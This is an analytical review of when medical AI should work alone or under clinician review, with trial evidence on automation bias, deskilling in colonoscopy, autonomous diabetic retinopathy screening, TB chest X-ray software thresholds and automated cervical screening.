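Review can be worth paying for even if reviewers miss most of the AI's errors. In the earlier cancer example, an AI cleared 600 of 1,000 women and missed 1.2 cancers. If a radiologist reread all 600 mammograms and found 39% of the missed cancers, the rate for readers with AI in the eye-tracking study, finding each extra cancer would take about 1,280 readings. At 71%, the rate for readers without AI, it would take about 700. Both are below the 2,000 readings per extra cancer that the imaginary health service would accept, not counting any needless recalls the radiologist adds. The price of a reading and the number of available readers therefore matter as much as the reviewers' accuracy.

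Review also doesn't have to be slow. In the study of lung clots, the average time from ordering a scan to the diagnosis was 3.57 hours before the health system introduced the AI and 3.72 hours afterwards, even though the system handled 16% more scans. Sánchez also reports a trial at four US-style comprehensive stroke centres, where software detected blocked arteries and alerted the team, but doctors still made the treatment decision. The software shortened the wait for clot removal by about 11 minutes.

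Delay is a bigger problem when the result arrives after the patient has gone home, because fewer patients may then get follow-up care. If review is compulsory, a clinic with no reader can't offer the test. The experiments above don't measure either loss, because their cases came from patients who had already had the test.

### Keeping the skill to judge

The best evidence on whether doctors lose skill after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy, where AI can draw a box around a suspected polyp on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues, whose 2025 study Sánchez reviews, compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres began using it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The study was not randomised,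 so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but no lasting change remained after adjustment for differences between patients.

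Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured skill after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. The Polish doctors' loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That would be reassuring for a hospital that stops using AI, but a clinician who reviews AI results uses the AI every day, as the Polish doctors did. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, too few to rule out a modest decline.

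The fourth premise is therefore uncertain rather than false. If doctors' skills do fade, full autonomy would not solve the problem, because doctors get no practice with types of cases they never see.

### What the experiments leave out

The best reply in defense of clinician review is that these experiments test the wrong errors. Most use ordinary images with plausible mistakes that anyone would struggle to catch. Clinicians may be far better at catching gross errors on cases unlike any in the AI's training data. For example, a radiologist may see at once that the AI's report makes no sense if the patient has had a lung removed or someone has uploaded the wrong person's X-ray.

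Clinicians can also use information that the AI doesn't have. They can compare today's image with one from five years ago and see that a worrying spot hasn't changed. They can read the patient's history, which improved accuracy in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, while the AI's predictions did not. Patients can also tell them things that might change the diagnosis, such as having had radiotherapy on that side.

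This argument is strong for some kinds of review, but much weaker if the reviewer is a remote reader who sees only the same photograph as the AI. Simple rules can also catch some unusual cases in advance, but only those the designers thought of. For example, the bowel-biopsy program leaves transplant patients to a pathologist.

Reviewers who see one patient at a time also cannot easily notice that a system performs poorly overall. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

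In MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than radiologists without it. This is good evidence for giving radiologists AI. Defenders of review can also cite trials like this one, but MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't show what the radiologists added.

### Giving the AI and the clinician different cases

If doctors are bad at combining their own judgment with the AI's, one solution is role separation, in which the AI decides some cases alone and a clinician decides the others without seeing the AI's answer. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to calculate the best arrangement for each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of radiologists' time. For most cases, it was either the AI alone or the radiologist alone. If radiologists had combined the two sources of information correctly, many more cases would have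 gone to a radiologist with AI.

An invented example shows why. Suppose an AI is confident about 700 of 1,000 cases. It gets 1% of those wrong and 15% of the other 300. Reviewers correct 40% of its errors and wrongly change 1% of its correct results. Clinicians who read the 300 uncertain cases without AI get 10% wrong.

| Arrangement | Errors in the 700 | Errors in the 300 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
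| AI alone | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| Clinician reviews every result | 11 | 30 | 41 |
| AI and clinician take different cases | 7 | 30 | 37 |

Role separation produces the fewest errors and requires 300 clinician readings instead of 1,000. Reviewing the AI's confident results corrects about 3 errors but adds about 7. If reviewers wrongly changed only 0.2% of correct results, however, reviewing everything would leave 33 errors, the fewest of any option.

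Whether review helps also depends on the kind of error. If the 3 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 7 new ones were needless referrals, a health service that considered a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless referral would still want the review.

Role separation should therefore work better than universal review when the AI makes very few serious errors on the cases it keeps and its confidence reliably identifies those cases. The case for role separation is stronger if the clinician has no extra information about those cases, or if there are so few clinicians that checking easy cases delays the hard ones. Role separation is a poor choice when the AI is confidently wrong about a dangerous disease that a clinician would easily recognise.

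The clinicians' accuracy may also shift once they see only the selected cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that a list with an unusually high share of cancers subconsciously changes how readily radiologists call an image suspicious. The calculation by Agarwal and colleagues used past cases and a single AI, so a clinic would need to test its own arrangement before trusting it.

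### Review and signatures

The easiest improvement is probably to have clinicians record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Conti and colleagues describe how readers in MASAI looked at each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them. A reader who starts from a normal AI report may never look for a suspicious spot, but one who has already noted the spot has to decide whether to dismiss it.

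Other proposals are less certain to work. Dratsch suggested to the RSNA, the radiological society that published his experiment, that showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable could reduce automation bias. But the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw probabilities and were no more accurate on average. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) recommends making it easy for clinicians to disagree with the AI, having them explicitly confirm its recommendation before it enters the medical record, and auditing errors. Auditing seems the most useful of these, because reviewers can't learn which of their overrides were mistakes unless someone tells them what the patient turned out to have.

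Clinician review makes an AI result safer when the clinician has information the AI lacks, enough time to use it, and the authority to change the result. For example, a radiologist might compare a new scan with old ones and call the patient about a discrepancy. These conditions aren't met when a doctor opens the AI's report first, sees the same image the AI used, and has 20 seconds to approve the result. A clinic that relies on such approvals should judge the AI as if it were working alone.

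## Diabetic eye disease: autonomy where many patients go untested

In diabetic retinopathy, high blood sugar damages the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. About 30% of people with diabetes have it, according to a 2026 review in the journal Retinal Physician. The first autonomous diagnostic system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine tests for this disease. Trials give good evidence that such systems are accurate and get more people tested. There is less evidence on how many patients then see a specialist, and none of the trials below measured whether the test saved anyone's sight.

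### The disease and the missed examinations

Diabetic eye disease begins with damage to the retina's small blood vessels and nerve cells. If the vessels leak, fluid can collect in the macula, the part of the retina used for reading and recognising faces. This is diabetic macular oedema. In the most advanced stage, proliferative retinopathy, fragile new vessels grow and may bleed into the eye.

Diabetic eye disease is most treatable in its early stages, but these often cause no symptoms. Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy* explains that vision sometimes changes and then recovers, and people put it down to age. Laser treatment or injections into the eye can often prevent further loss but can't reliably restore lost sight, so guidelines recommend regular examinations even for people with diabetes who see well.

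England's National Health Service (NHS) began a national screening programme in 2003. By 2017–18 it was testing 2.2 million people a year, about 83% of those eligible. By 2009–10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults, for the first time in at least five decades. Better diabetes care may explain some of that change. Human graders read the programme's retinal photographs, so a country with enough graders can run a successful programme without autonomous AI.

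The United States has no national screening programme. Retinal Physician reports that fewer than two-thirds of American adults with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) cites a much lower national figure, 15% in 2018. The two figures probably cover different groups. Either way, millions of people miss their examination, and for them the realistic alternative to an AI test is often no test.

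### One patient's test

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes visits her general practice for a routine check. She sees well and has never been diagnosed with retinopathy. A staff member uses a tabletop camera to take two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one centred on the macula.

The software first checks the focus, colour and exposure of the photographs and whether they show the right part of the retina. The operator has up to three attempts to take photographs that pass. If all three fail, the operator gives the patient drops to widen the pupils, waits up to half an hour and has another three attempts. In the trial that led to the FDA's authorisation, 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs and 24% needed the drops (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic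 system*). The operators had never photographed an eye before and had received four hours of training.

Once the photographs pass, separate detectors look for signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their outputs into one result for the patient. Within about a minute, the woman learns whether she should see a specialist or have another test in 12 months. If the software can't get usable photographs, she should see a specialist.

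A positive result means the software has detected "more than mild" retinopathy, a category that includes macular oedema, but the patient may not need treatment. US guidelines recommend immediate evaluation for severe disease or macular oedema, but only more frequent check-ups for moderate disease. The benefit of a needed referral, one side of the benefit-harm formula, is therefore much larger for some patients than for others.

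### The IDx-DR trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites in 2017 to test IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. IDx, the developer, paid for the trial, but the FDA advised on its design. An outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the trial ended.

The researchers compared the AI with a much more thorough examination. Certified photographers took four pairs of wide-field stereo photographs of each eye, covering more than twice the area shown in the AI's images. Three readers at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without knowing the AI's result. The photographers also took optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the thickness of the retina and so any swelling. The 819 people with complete results divided as follows.

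| AI result | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. Specificity needed adjusting because, partway through, the researchers began recruiting people with especially high blood sugar to find enough cases.

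The result only narrowly exceeded the sensitivity goal of 85%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the goal. The trial statistically ruled out a sensitivity below 75%.

More reassuringly, the AI caught everyone whose retinopathy was beyond the lower end of moderate, including all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy. It was less reliable for macular oedema, missing 3 of the 19 people whose OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula. Swelling without other signs may not be visible in a flat photograph, and even the reading centre recognised only 6 of the 19 from its stereo photographs.

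Clinicians may miss more disease than the AI. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye with a lens and light caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. *Artificial intelligence-driven transformations in diabetes care* describes a comparison of 521 patients in which another system, EyeArt, caught 96% of cases and the ophthalmologists caught 27%. The ophthalmologists raised fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 99% against EyeArt's 88%.

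These comparisons probably exaggerate the AI's advantage, because the standard is a grade based on photographs and many of the extra cases may be moderate ones that need only closer monitoring. Even so, the ophthalmologists' highest figure (73%) is much closer to the earlier example's lower assumption for specialists (75%) than to its main one (95%).

### Patients without a usable image

The sensitivity of 87.2% excludes people for whom the AI gave no result. This happened to 33 of the 852 people with a reading-centre grade, and 10 of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy. If a clinic refers all 33 to a specialist, it refers 183 of the 208 people with more than mild retinopathy, or 88%. If it treats "no result" as negative, it refers only 173, or 83%.

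Cataracts cloud the lens and make poor images more likely. Patients with cataracts needed significantly more imaging attempts and more often needed drops. A clinic with many older patients should therefore expect more failures than the trial's 4%.

Working conditions matter too. Retinal Physician describes a study of community screening in Thailand in which an AI matched retina specialists, but quality checks rejected 8% to 39% of images. Poor lighting and unreliable internet disrupted the screening. If a third of a clinic's patients get no result, referring them all is safe but may overwhelm the specialist, and the AI has then saved little work.

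### Diseases the software does not look for

The woman in the example might leave thinking that her eyes are healthy, even though the software checked for only one disease. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the AI gave 6 of them a negative result. It also gave a negative result to 13 of the 26 people with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration.

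Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that only about two of the 819 would have had some form of glaucoma and not been referred. They add that screening for glaucoma and macular degeneration, unlike screening for retinopathy, lacks widespread evidence of effectiveness. That is a good reason not to require the software to find every eye disease. But this reasoning does not hold if a patient who used to see an optometrist every year stops going because of a negative AI result. The AI test has then replaced a broader examination, and the clinic needs to tell her that it covers only diabetic eye disease.

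### EyeArt and AEYE-DS

Two more systems have FDA clearance. One is EyeArt, which Ipp, Liljenquist and colleagues (2021) tested on 893 people at 15 US sites in *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection*. The reference standard was again a reading centre's grade from wide-field photographs. EyeArt's sensitivity was 95.5% and its specificity was 85.0%, or 87.8% after correcting for the extra cases recruited. It could grade 87.4% of eyes without dilating drops. Giving drops to the patients whose images it could not grade raised that to 97.4%.

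These figures are hard to compare with IDx-DR's. They are per eye rather than per patient, and a person with two healthy eyes has two chances of a false alarm. Also, nine of the sites were eye clinics, whose patients and staff may differ from those in general practice.

The third system, AEYE-DS, needs only one photograph of each eye. Its developer's staff report three studies in Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, using a design close to that of the IDx-DR trial:

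| Study | Camera | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1 | Tabletop | 93% | 91% | 60% |
| AEYE-2 | Handheld | 92% | 94% | 68% |
| AEYE-3 | Handheld | 93% | 89% | 53% |

The system gave a result for about 99% of patients, and around nine in ten didn't need drops. Avoiding drops could matter a great deal in general practice. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues argue that only eye-care providers can give them, partly because of liability, although general-practice staff did so in the IDx-DR trial.

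Dvey-Aharon and colleagues also claim that AEYE-DS is more accurate than IDx-DR. It may be, but the evidence is weak. AEYE-1's confidence interval for sensitivity, 83% to 97%, overlaps with most of IDx-DR's. The 317 participants in AEYE-2 were all from AEYE-1, photographed again with a different camera, so the paper's total of more than 1,200 patients appears to count them twice.

Accuracy also depends on the camera. The maker of LumineticsCore developed a version for a handheld camera and tested it at eight primary care sites. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, which reports the test, describes the handheld camera as giving less contrast and showing less of the retina than the tabletop one. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who sell a competing product, put the handheld version's sensitivity at 81% and its specificity at 82%. A clinic therefore can't assume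 that a system proven on one camera will work as well on a cheaper one.

### What happened in the ACCESS trial

In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues measured how many of 164 young people with diabetes at two sites in Baltimore completed an eye examination and how many saw an eye-care provider. Half the participants had the IDx-DR test during their visit to the diabetes clinic. The rest received a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist and an explanation of why the examination mattered.

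Everyone in the AI group completed the test, compared with 22% of the other group within six months. As with the camera in the earlier example, most of the difference comes from testing patients where they already are. Wolf and colleagues compared the AI with standard referral. They had considered comparing it with remote reading of photographs instead, and they recommend that future studies do so.

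Of the 25 young people with a positive AI result, 16 (64%) saw an eye-care provider. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the other group, but that group had only heard that they were due for a routine examination. About one in five of all the young people in each group saw an eye-care provider (16 of 81 and 18 of 82), so the AI changed which young people went but did not increase the number.

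That could be a benefit, because the people who attended were more likely to have disease. A retina specialist reviewed the AI group's photographs, and the reported sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 78.9% imply that 10 of the 25 positive results were correct and 15 were false. If people with true positives were as likely to attend as those with false positives, about six of the ten with disease reached a provider, whereas none of the 18 people who attended in the other group had disease.

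The trial did not test diagnosis in children entirely without clinician review. Participants were 8 to 21 years old, below the FDA's authorised minimum age of 22, so the specialist looked at every image as a precaution. Patients heard the AI's result at once, but the specialist could have caught a missed case afterwards.

### How many positives reach a specialist

Autonomous AI can give patients an immediate result, which is an advantage over a remote reader, and a trial in Rwanda, RAIDERS, measured its effect. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that the trial included 275 people whose AI result called for a referral. Half learned the result immediately, and half waited for a human to grade the photographs. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited.

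The human group's follow-up rate was therefore about 77% of the AI group's. In the earlier example of a camera in general practice, the AI led to more treated cases than a remote specialist if the specialist's patients followed up at less than 92% of the rate of the AI's patients. On these figures, the AI's faster results would more than make up for its lower accuracy. The statistical evidence is borderline (p = 0.048). A human reader who gave results while the patient was still in the building would also remove the difference.

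For follow-up elsewhere, Wolf and colleagues cite rates of 5% to 30% after remote screening, and one study in which immediate results raised the rate from 35% to 72%. Even the higher rates leave many people diagnosed but without care. In ACCESS, the nine who didn't attend were more likely to be Black and to have Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, although the numbers were too small to be sure. Without needing better software, a clinic could book the specialist appointment before the patient leaves and phone those who miss it.

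Some places have nobody to refer patients to. About 80% of people with diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries, while most of the world's roughly 233,000 ophthalmologists work in richer ones. If a district tests 10,000 people, 10% of whom have more than mild retinopathy, a system as accurate as IDx-DR will refer about 1,700, roughly half of them false alarms. If the only eye clinic can see 500, someone has to decide who goes first, and a yes-or-no result doesn't show who is most urgent. EyeArt gives a separate result for vision-threatening disease, which a crowded clinic could use to set priorities.

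AI may also free some of specialists' time. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* reports that clinics in Bangladesh were more productive when autonomous AI tested patients without symptoms or known diabetic eye disease. The trial involved only three specialists in one health system. Its results apply most directly to clinics where patients queue without appointments, because specialists there can use any time saved to see the next patient. Saving specialists' time won't get more people treated where appointments go unused because patients don't turn up.

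### False alarms when the systems face the same patients

When systems are tested in separate trials, one may score higher only because its patients were easier to assess. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* by running eight commercial systems on the same photographs, from 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. The maker of IDx-DR was among the 25 manufacturers they invited but did not take part. They used the final human grade as the reference standard. Results from four of the systems show the range.

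| System | Referable disease detected | False alarms among people without it | Positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 47.0% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 39.4% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 26.1% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 16.9% |

EyeArt's false-alarm rate is far higher than in its US trial, partly because Rudnicka and colleagues counted any sign of retinopathy, and any image the system couldn't assess, as a positive result. England and the US also define a case differently. Someone at level 35 on the standard severity scale, with no disease in the macula, counts as a case in the US trials but not in England. Flagging that person could therefore be recorded as correct in the US trial and as a false alarm in the English study.

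The share of positive results that are correct also depends on prevalence. In the IDx-DR trial, where about 24% of people had the disease, 73% of positive results were correct. With the same adjusted sensitivity and specificity, only about a third would be correct at a prevalence of 5%. A false alarm usually means an extra appointment and perhaps a few hours of blurred vision from eye drops. This is a small harm to one patient, but half a million extra appointments would be a serious problem for a health service.

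England's proposed use of AI avoids most of these appointments. Human graders would still review every positive result before anyone went to hospital, and the AI would clear most of the rest alone, with humans checking a sample. This partial autonomy lets the AI decide whom to clear, which is usually the more dangerous decision to get wrong. The risk seems tolerable. The eight systems detected 95.8% to 99.5% of proliferative retinopathy, while the human graders who see the photographs first detected 96.4% of its active form. In 18,887 visits by people with referable disease and good eyesight, each system missed 5 to 24 people who needed an urgent referral.

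Most people the AI wrongly clears will also be tested again a year later. That protection is getting weaker, because the London programme has tested some people every two years since October 2023.

Retinal Physician calculates that the best-performing system would remove 77% of visits from the human grading queue, and the worst 26%. The 77% figure matches MONA, which missed about 16% of referable disease, so the system that saves the most work may not be the best one for a programme to buy. Scotland has used automated triage since 2011. A newer Scottish system, tested on 11 years of past data, could cut manual grading to about 44% of visits while detecting 96.6% of observable disease.

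Not every product does this well. The same review describes a test of seven systems on photographs from 23,724 US veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. One system caught only 74% of proliferative retinopathy cases. The researchers didn't name the systems, so buyers couldn't tell which ones performed poorly.

### Payment and use in the United States

American clinics can bill insurers for the autonomous test under code 92229. Health plans also have a reason to support it, because the share of their diabetic members who get an eye examination counts towards their quality scores. But Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report that IDx-DR and EyeArt account for less than 0.1% of US screenings.

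The maker of IDx-DR, which accepts liability for the software by contract, has reported that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. If both figures are right, most of those clinics must test very few patients, which limits how far the test can close the gap in examinations. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues blame the low use on the eye drops, the number of photographs and the bulky cameras, all of which their own product is meant to avoid. Retinal Physician also mentions staff training, links to patient records and uncertain long-term payment.

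### Where the evidence applies

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Its trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, and anyone who had received laser treatment, eye injections or retinal surgery. The AEYE-DS studies had similar exclusions and also left out pregnant women. So a man who reports new floaters needs a specialist, even if the camera is available and the AI would probably return a negative result. A woman whose retinopathy the AI detected last year shouldn't be tested with it again to see whether the disease has got worse.

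Within those limits, the case for autonomous referral is strong when patients would otherwise miss their examination, the clinic uses a camera on which the system has proved accurate, and a specialist can see the people it refers. The case is much weaker where a remote reader could return a result the same day. Autonomous clearance is also reasonable, provided patients return for regular tests and know to seek help if their sight changes.

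This conclusion should not be extended to eye screening in general. Somerville, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening*, reviewed 12 studies of AI for other eye conditions in children, including retinoblastoma, an eye cancer, and retinopathy of prematurity, which affects babies born early. They found promising accuracy but judged routine autonomous use premature. Many of the studies came from a single centre, included few of the most serious cases or had little testing on outside data.

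A patient whose diabetic retinopathy is missed usually has another chance to be diagnosed at next year's test, but in babies, retinopathy of prematurity and retinoblastoma can progress rapidly. Babies are also harder to photograph well because they move and can't follow instructions. A system for babies would need its own trial, with a plan for every child whose images are unusable.

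## Tuberculosis and cervical screening: what a confirmatory test changes

A patient with a positive result from the diabetic eye test has to see a specialist. In tuberculosis screening, a positive result from AI leads to a sputum test that costs about $17 and needs no specialist. This second test stops most of the AI's false alarms before anyone starts treatment. Some cervical screening with AI would have no confirmatory test, because a nurse would treat the woman on the day of her result.

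### From chest X-ray to sputum test

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial infection that usually attacks the lungs and spreads through the air. It is curable, but health services failed to diagnose or report about 2.7 million of the 10.8 million people who fell ill with it in 2023 (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, 2025). Health services miss many cases when they wait for people to come in with a cough. The TB TRIAGE+ trial screened 20,023 adults in Lesotho and South Africa, and 46% of those with confirmed TB had none of the four main symptoms (IDSA Reporter, *Adding CRP to CAD-guided TB screening offers no benefit*, 2026).

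Some programmes therefore take X-ray machines into communities. An operator takes a digital chest X-ray, and software scores the image, often from 0 to 100, for how strongly it suggests TB. People who score above the programme's threshold cough up sputum, and a machine checks the sample for DNA from the TB bacterium. One common test, Xpert Ultra, uses a disposable cartridge for each sample. People who test positive start several months of antibiotics. People with a low X-ray score may go home without a sputum test.

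If no clinician looks at the X-ray, the software both refers and clears patients autonomously. The sputum test checks only the referrals.

### The WHO recommendation

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that software "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over, wherever it already recommended TB screening. The recommendation also covers triage, the sorting of patients who come to a clinic ill. It is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

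WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes three independent evaluations of CAD4TB, Lunit Insight CXR and qXR, using X-rays that the developers did not have for training. Each product's threshold was set to catch 90% of laboratory-confirmed cases, and WHO's expert panel compared the resulting specificity with the accuracy of human readers. Both varied widely between settings, but their ranges overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference between the software and human readers.

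Overlapping ranges are fairly weak evidence of equal accuracy, since a product at the bottom of its range could be much worse than a good reader. The panel reasonably replied that general practitioners with no radiology training read the X-rays in many clinics, so comparison with the skilled readers in the evaluations may have made the software look worse than it would in practice. A harder problem is that the evaluators could find the 90% threshold because they already knew who had TB, which a programme starting in a new district doesn't know.

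WHO (2025) has kept the recommendation. In June 2025 it announced that six products had met its standard after an independent assessment (EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025). It still did not recommend the software for children under 15, and it repeated that people who screen positive need a confirmatory test before treatment. In 2026 WHO began a pilot assessment of TB software under its prequalification programme, which checks the quality of medical products for the countries and agencies that buy them (WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*).

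### How the threshold trades missed cases for cartridges

Scott and colleagues ran version 7 of CAD4TB on X-rays from 501 people with TB and 938 without, all from community screening in South Africa. At the developer's threshold of 50, the software caught 62% of cases with a specificity of 90%. Catching 90% of cases required lowering the threshold to 5, which reduced specificity to 45%. No threshold met WHO's target of 90% sensitivity with 70% specificity. Expert readers also missed the target, with 86% sensitivity and 50% specificity when any abnormality counted as positive.

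The researchers then calculated what would happen to 10,000 people, 100 of them with TB.

| Strategy | Sputum tests | Cases found | Cases missed | People wrongly diagnosed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputum test for everyone | 10,000 | 65 | 35 | 198 | $305,338 |
| Software, threshold 5 | 5,545 | 59 | 41 | 109 | $220,036 |
| Software, threshold 24 | 2,987 | 50 | 50 | 58 | $145,636 |
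| Software, threshold 50 | 1,082 | 40 | 60 | 20 | $89,086 |

The average cost of finding and treating a case is $2,207 at a threshold of 50 and $3,745 at a threshold of 5, but a programme deciding whether to lower its threshold needs the cost of each *extra* case. Going from 50 to 24 takes about 200 more sputum tests per extra case, or roughly $6,000. Going from 24 to 5 takes about 280 (roughly $8,000), and testing everyone takes just over 700 (roughly $14,000). These figures leave out the people whom an undiagnosed patient goes on to infect, so even the expensive cases may be worth finding.

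If the programme skipped the sputum test and treated everyone who scored above 5, it would treat 5,455 people without TB in order to reach 90 with it. At the study's figure of about $520 a person, treatment would cost about $2.9 million instead of $87,000. The sputum test reduces the number of needless treatments to 109. Most false alarms from the software then lead to no more than a used cartridge and some worry, which is why a programme can tolerate a specificity of 45%.

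The sputum test is much more specific than the software but less sensitive, finding only 65 of every 100 cases. At a threshold of 5, the software misses 10 of the 100 people with TB and the sputum test misses another 31, so a negative sputum test after a high score shouldn't be taken to rule out TB. Of the 168 people diagnosed, 109 don't have TB. The real number of false diagnoses could be higher, because the calculation assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. But someone who has had TB before may have scars that raise the X-ray score and traces of old bacterial DNA that turn the sputum test positive.

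Cheaper sputum tests would weaken the case for the software. In March 2026 WHO issued guidelines on portable tests that give a result in under an hour and cost less than half as much as many existing molecular tests, according to a statement carried by allAfrica. If the sputum test in the example were half the price and just as accurate, testing everyone would cost about $84,000 before treatment, compared with about $86,000 for X-raying everyone and testing only those the software scored above 5. The software would still save money overall, but only because about 90 fewer people would be treated needlessly.

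A new programme has no such table to work from. In Tondo, a poor and crowded part of Manila, Médecins Sans Frontières started with a threshold of 25 because at that level the software would refer 35% of people, the same share as the on-site radiologists. Min (2026) reports in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* that referrals rose to 37.5% within two weeks, so staff raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later they raised it to 32. Referrals fell from 32.6% to below 25%, and the share of everyone screened who had a positive sputum test fell from 4.9% to 4.2%.

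If nothing else changed, the last increase in the threshold avoided at least 760 sputum tests per 10,000 people but missed 70 cases, or about one case for every 11 tests avoided. That would be a very poor trade-off by the South African figures. The people screened later might have had less TB, but the referral rate and the yield can't show whether they did, because people below the threshold didn't get a sputum test. Matching the radiologists' referral rate also doesn't guarantee that the software refers the same people. A programme could check for missed cases by giving sputum tests to a random sample of people with low scores.

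Adding another cheap test between the X-ray and the sputum test can reduce the number of cases found and raise the cost per case. In TB TRIAGE+, one strategy gave people with intermediate X-ray scores a blood test for inflammation and asked for sputum only if the result was high. Another went straight from the X-ray software to the sputum test. It found 69 of the 73 people whose TB either strategy detected, while the strategy with the blood test found 60. The blood test also raised the cost per case by 37%.

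### People with a low score

At a threshold of 5, the software sends 4,455 of the 10,000 people home. Its negative predictive value is 99.8%, but it misses 10 of the 100 people with TB. At a threshold of 50, it misses 38.

The software is less accurate in people with HIV, who are more likely to die of TB. If one person with TB and one without are picked at random, it gives the person with TB the higher score 76% of the time among people with HIV, compared with 85% among people without HIV. It also did worse in people over 55, people who had had TB before and people without symptoms. But at a threshold of 5 it caught all 44 people whom Scott and colleagues classed as probably infectious. That is encouraging for stopping the spread of TB, although one of the signs they used to class people as infectious was a lung cavity on the X-ray, which favours any test that uses X-rays.

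As with the diabetic eye test, a clear result gives no information about other diseases. WHO's panel had no data on whether the software could distinguish TB from other lung conditions, and counted this as a drawback of replacing human readers.

### Automated visual evaluation of the cervix

Cervical cancer usually develops over years from precancer, abnormal tissue that a nurse or doctor can destroy or remove. Without a laboratory, a nurse can apply dilute acetic acid to the cervix and look for patches that turn white. The test is cheap but subjective. *Ensemble Deep Learning for Cervix Image Selection toward Improving Reliability* puts its typical sensitivity and specificity at about 70–80% and cites a study in which 20 gynaecologists fully agreed on only 56.8% of 919 cases.

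In automated visual evaluation, the nurse photographs the cervix and a neural network classifies the picture. In an early evaluation on a test set, the network outperformed human experts, especially in a key age group. But its developers had used more than 60,000 high-quality images, taken with a specialised camera during a seven-year study of over 9,000 women. These images are quite different from those a busy nurse takes in a clinic with a cheap phone.

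*The development of "automated visual evaluation" for cervical cancer screening* reports that the technique's network compares images pixel by pixel, so it tends to learn the patterns of one device and works well only on that device. No version worked reliably across devices when the paper appeared, and the paper concluded that programmes would need a dedicated camera with an algorithm trained on that camera's images. This is a serious restriction for a technique meant to run on whatever device a clinic can afford. *Cervical Imaging in the Low Resource Setting* compares five portable devices costing from $2,000 to $8,200, and some of them produce quite different kinds of image.

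A more optimistic review, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Cervical Cancer Screening on Images Taken during Visual Inspection*, reports no drop in performance on images from smartphones and other portable devices. The two accounts may be compatible, because an algorithm trained and tested on phone images can do well on them, while one trained on a specialised camera fails when a clinic switches to a phone. The review also warns that most studies used small sets of highly selected images, didn't reflect how rare the disease is in screening, and gave no confidence intervals.

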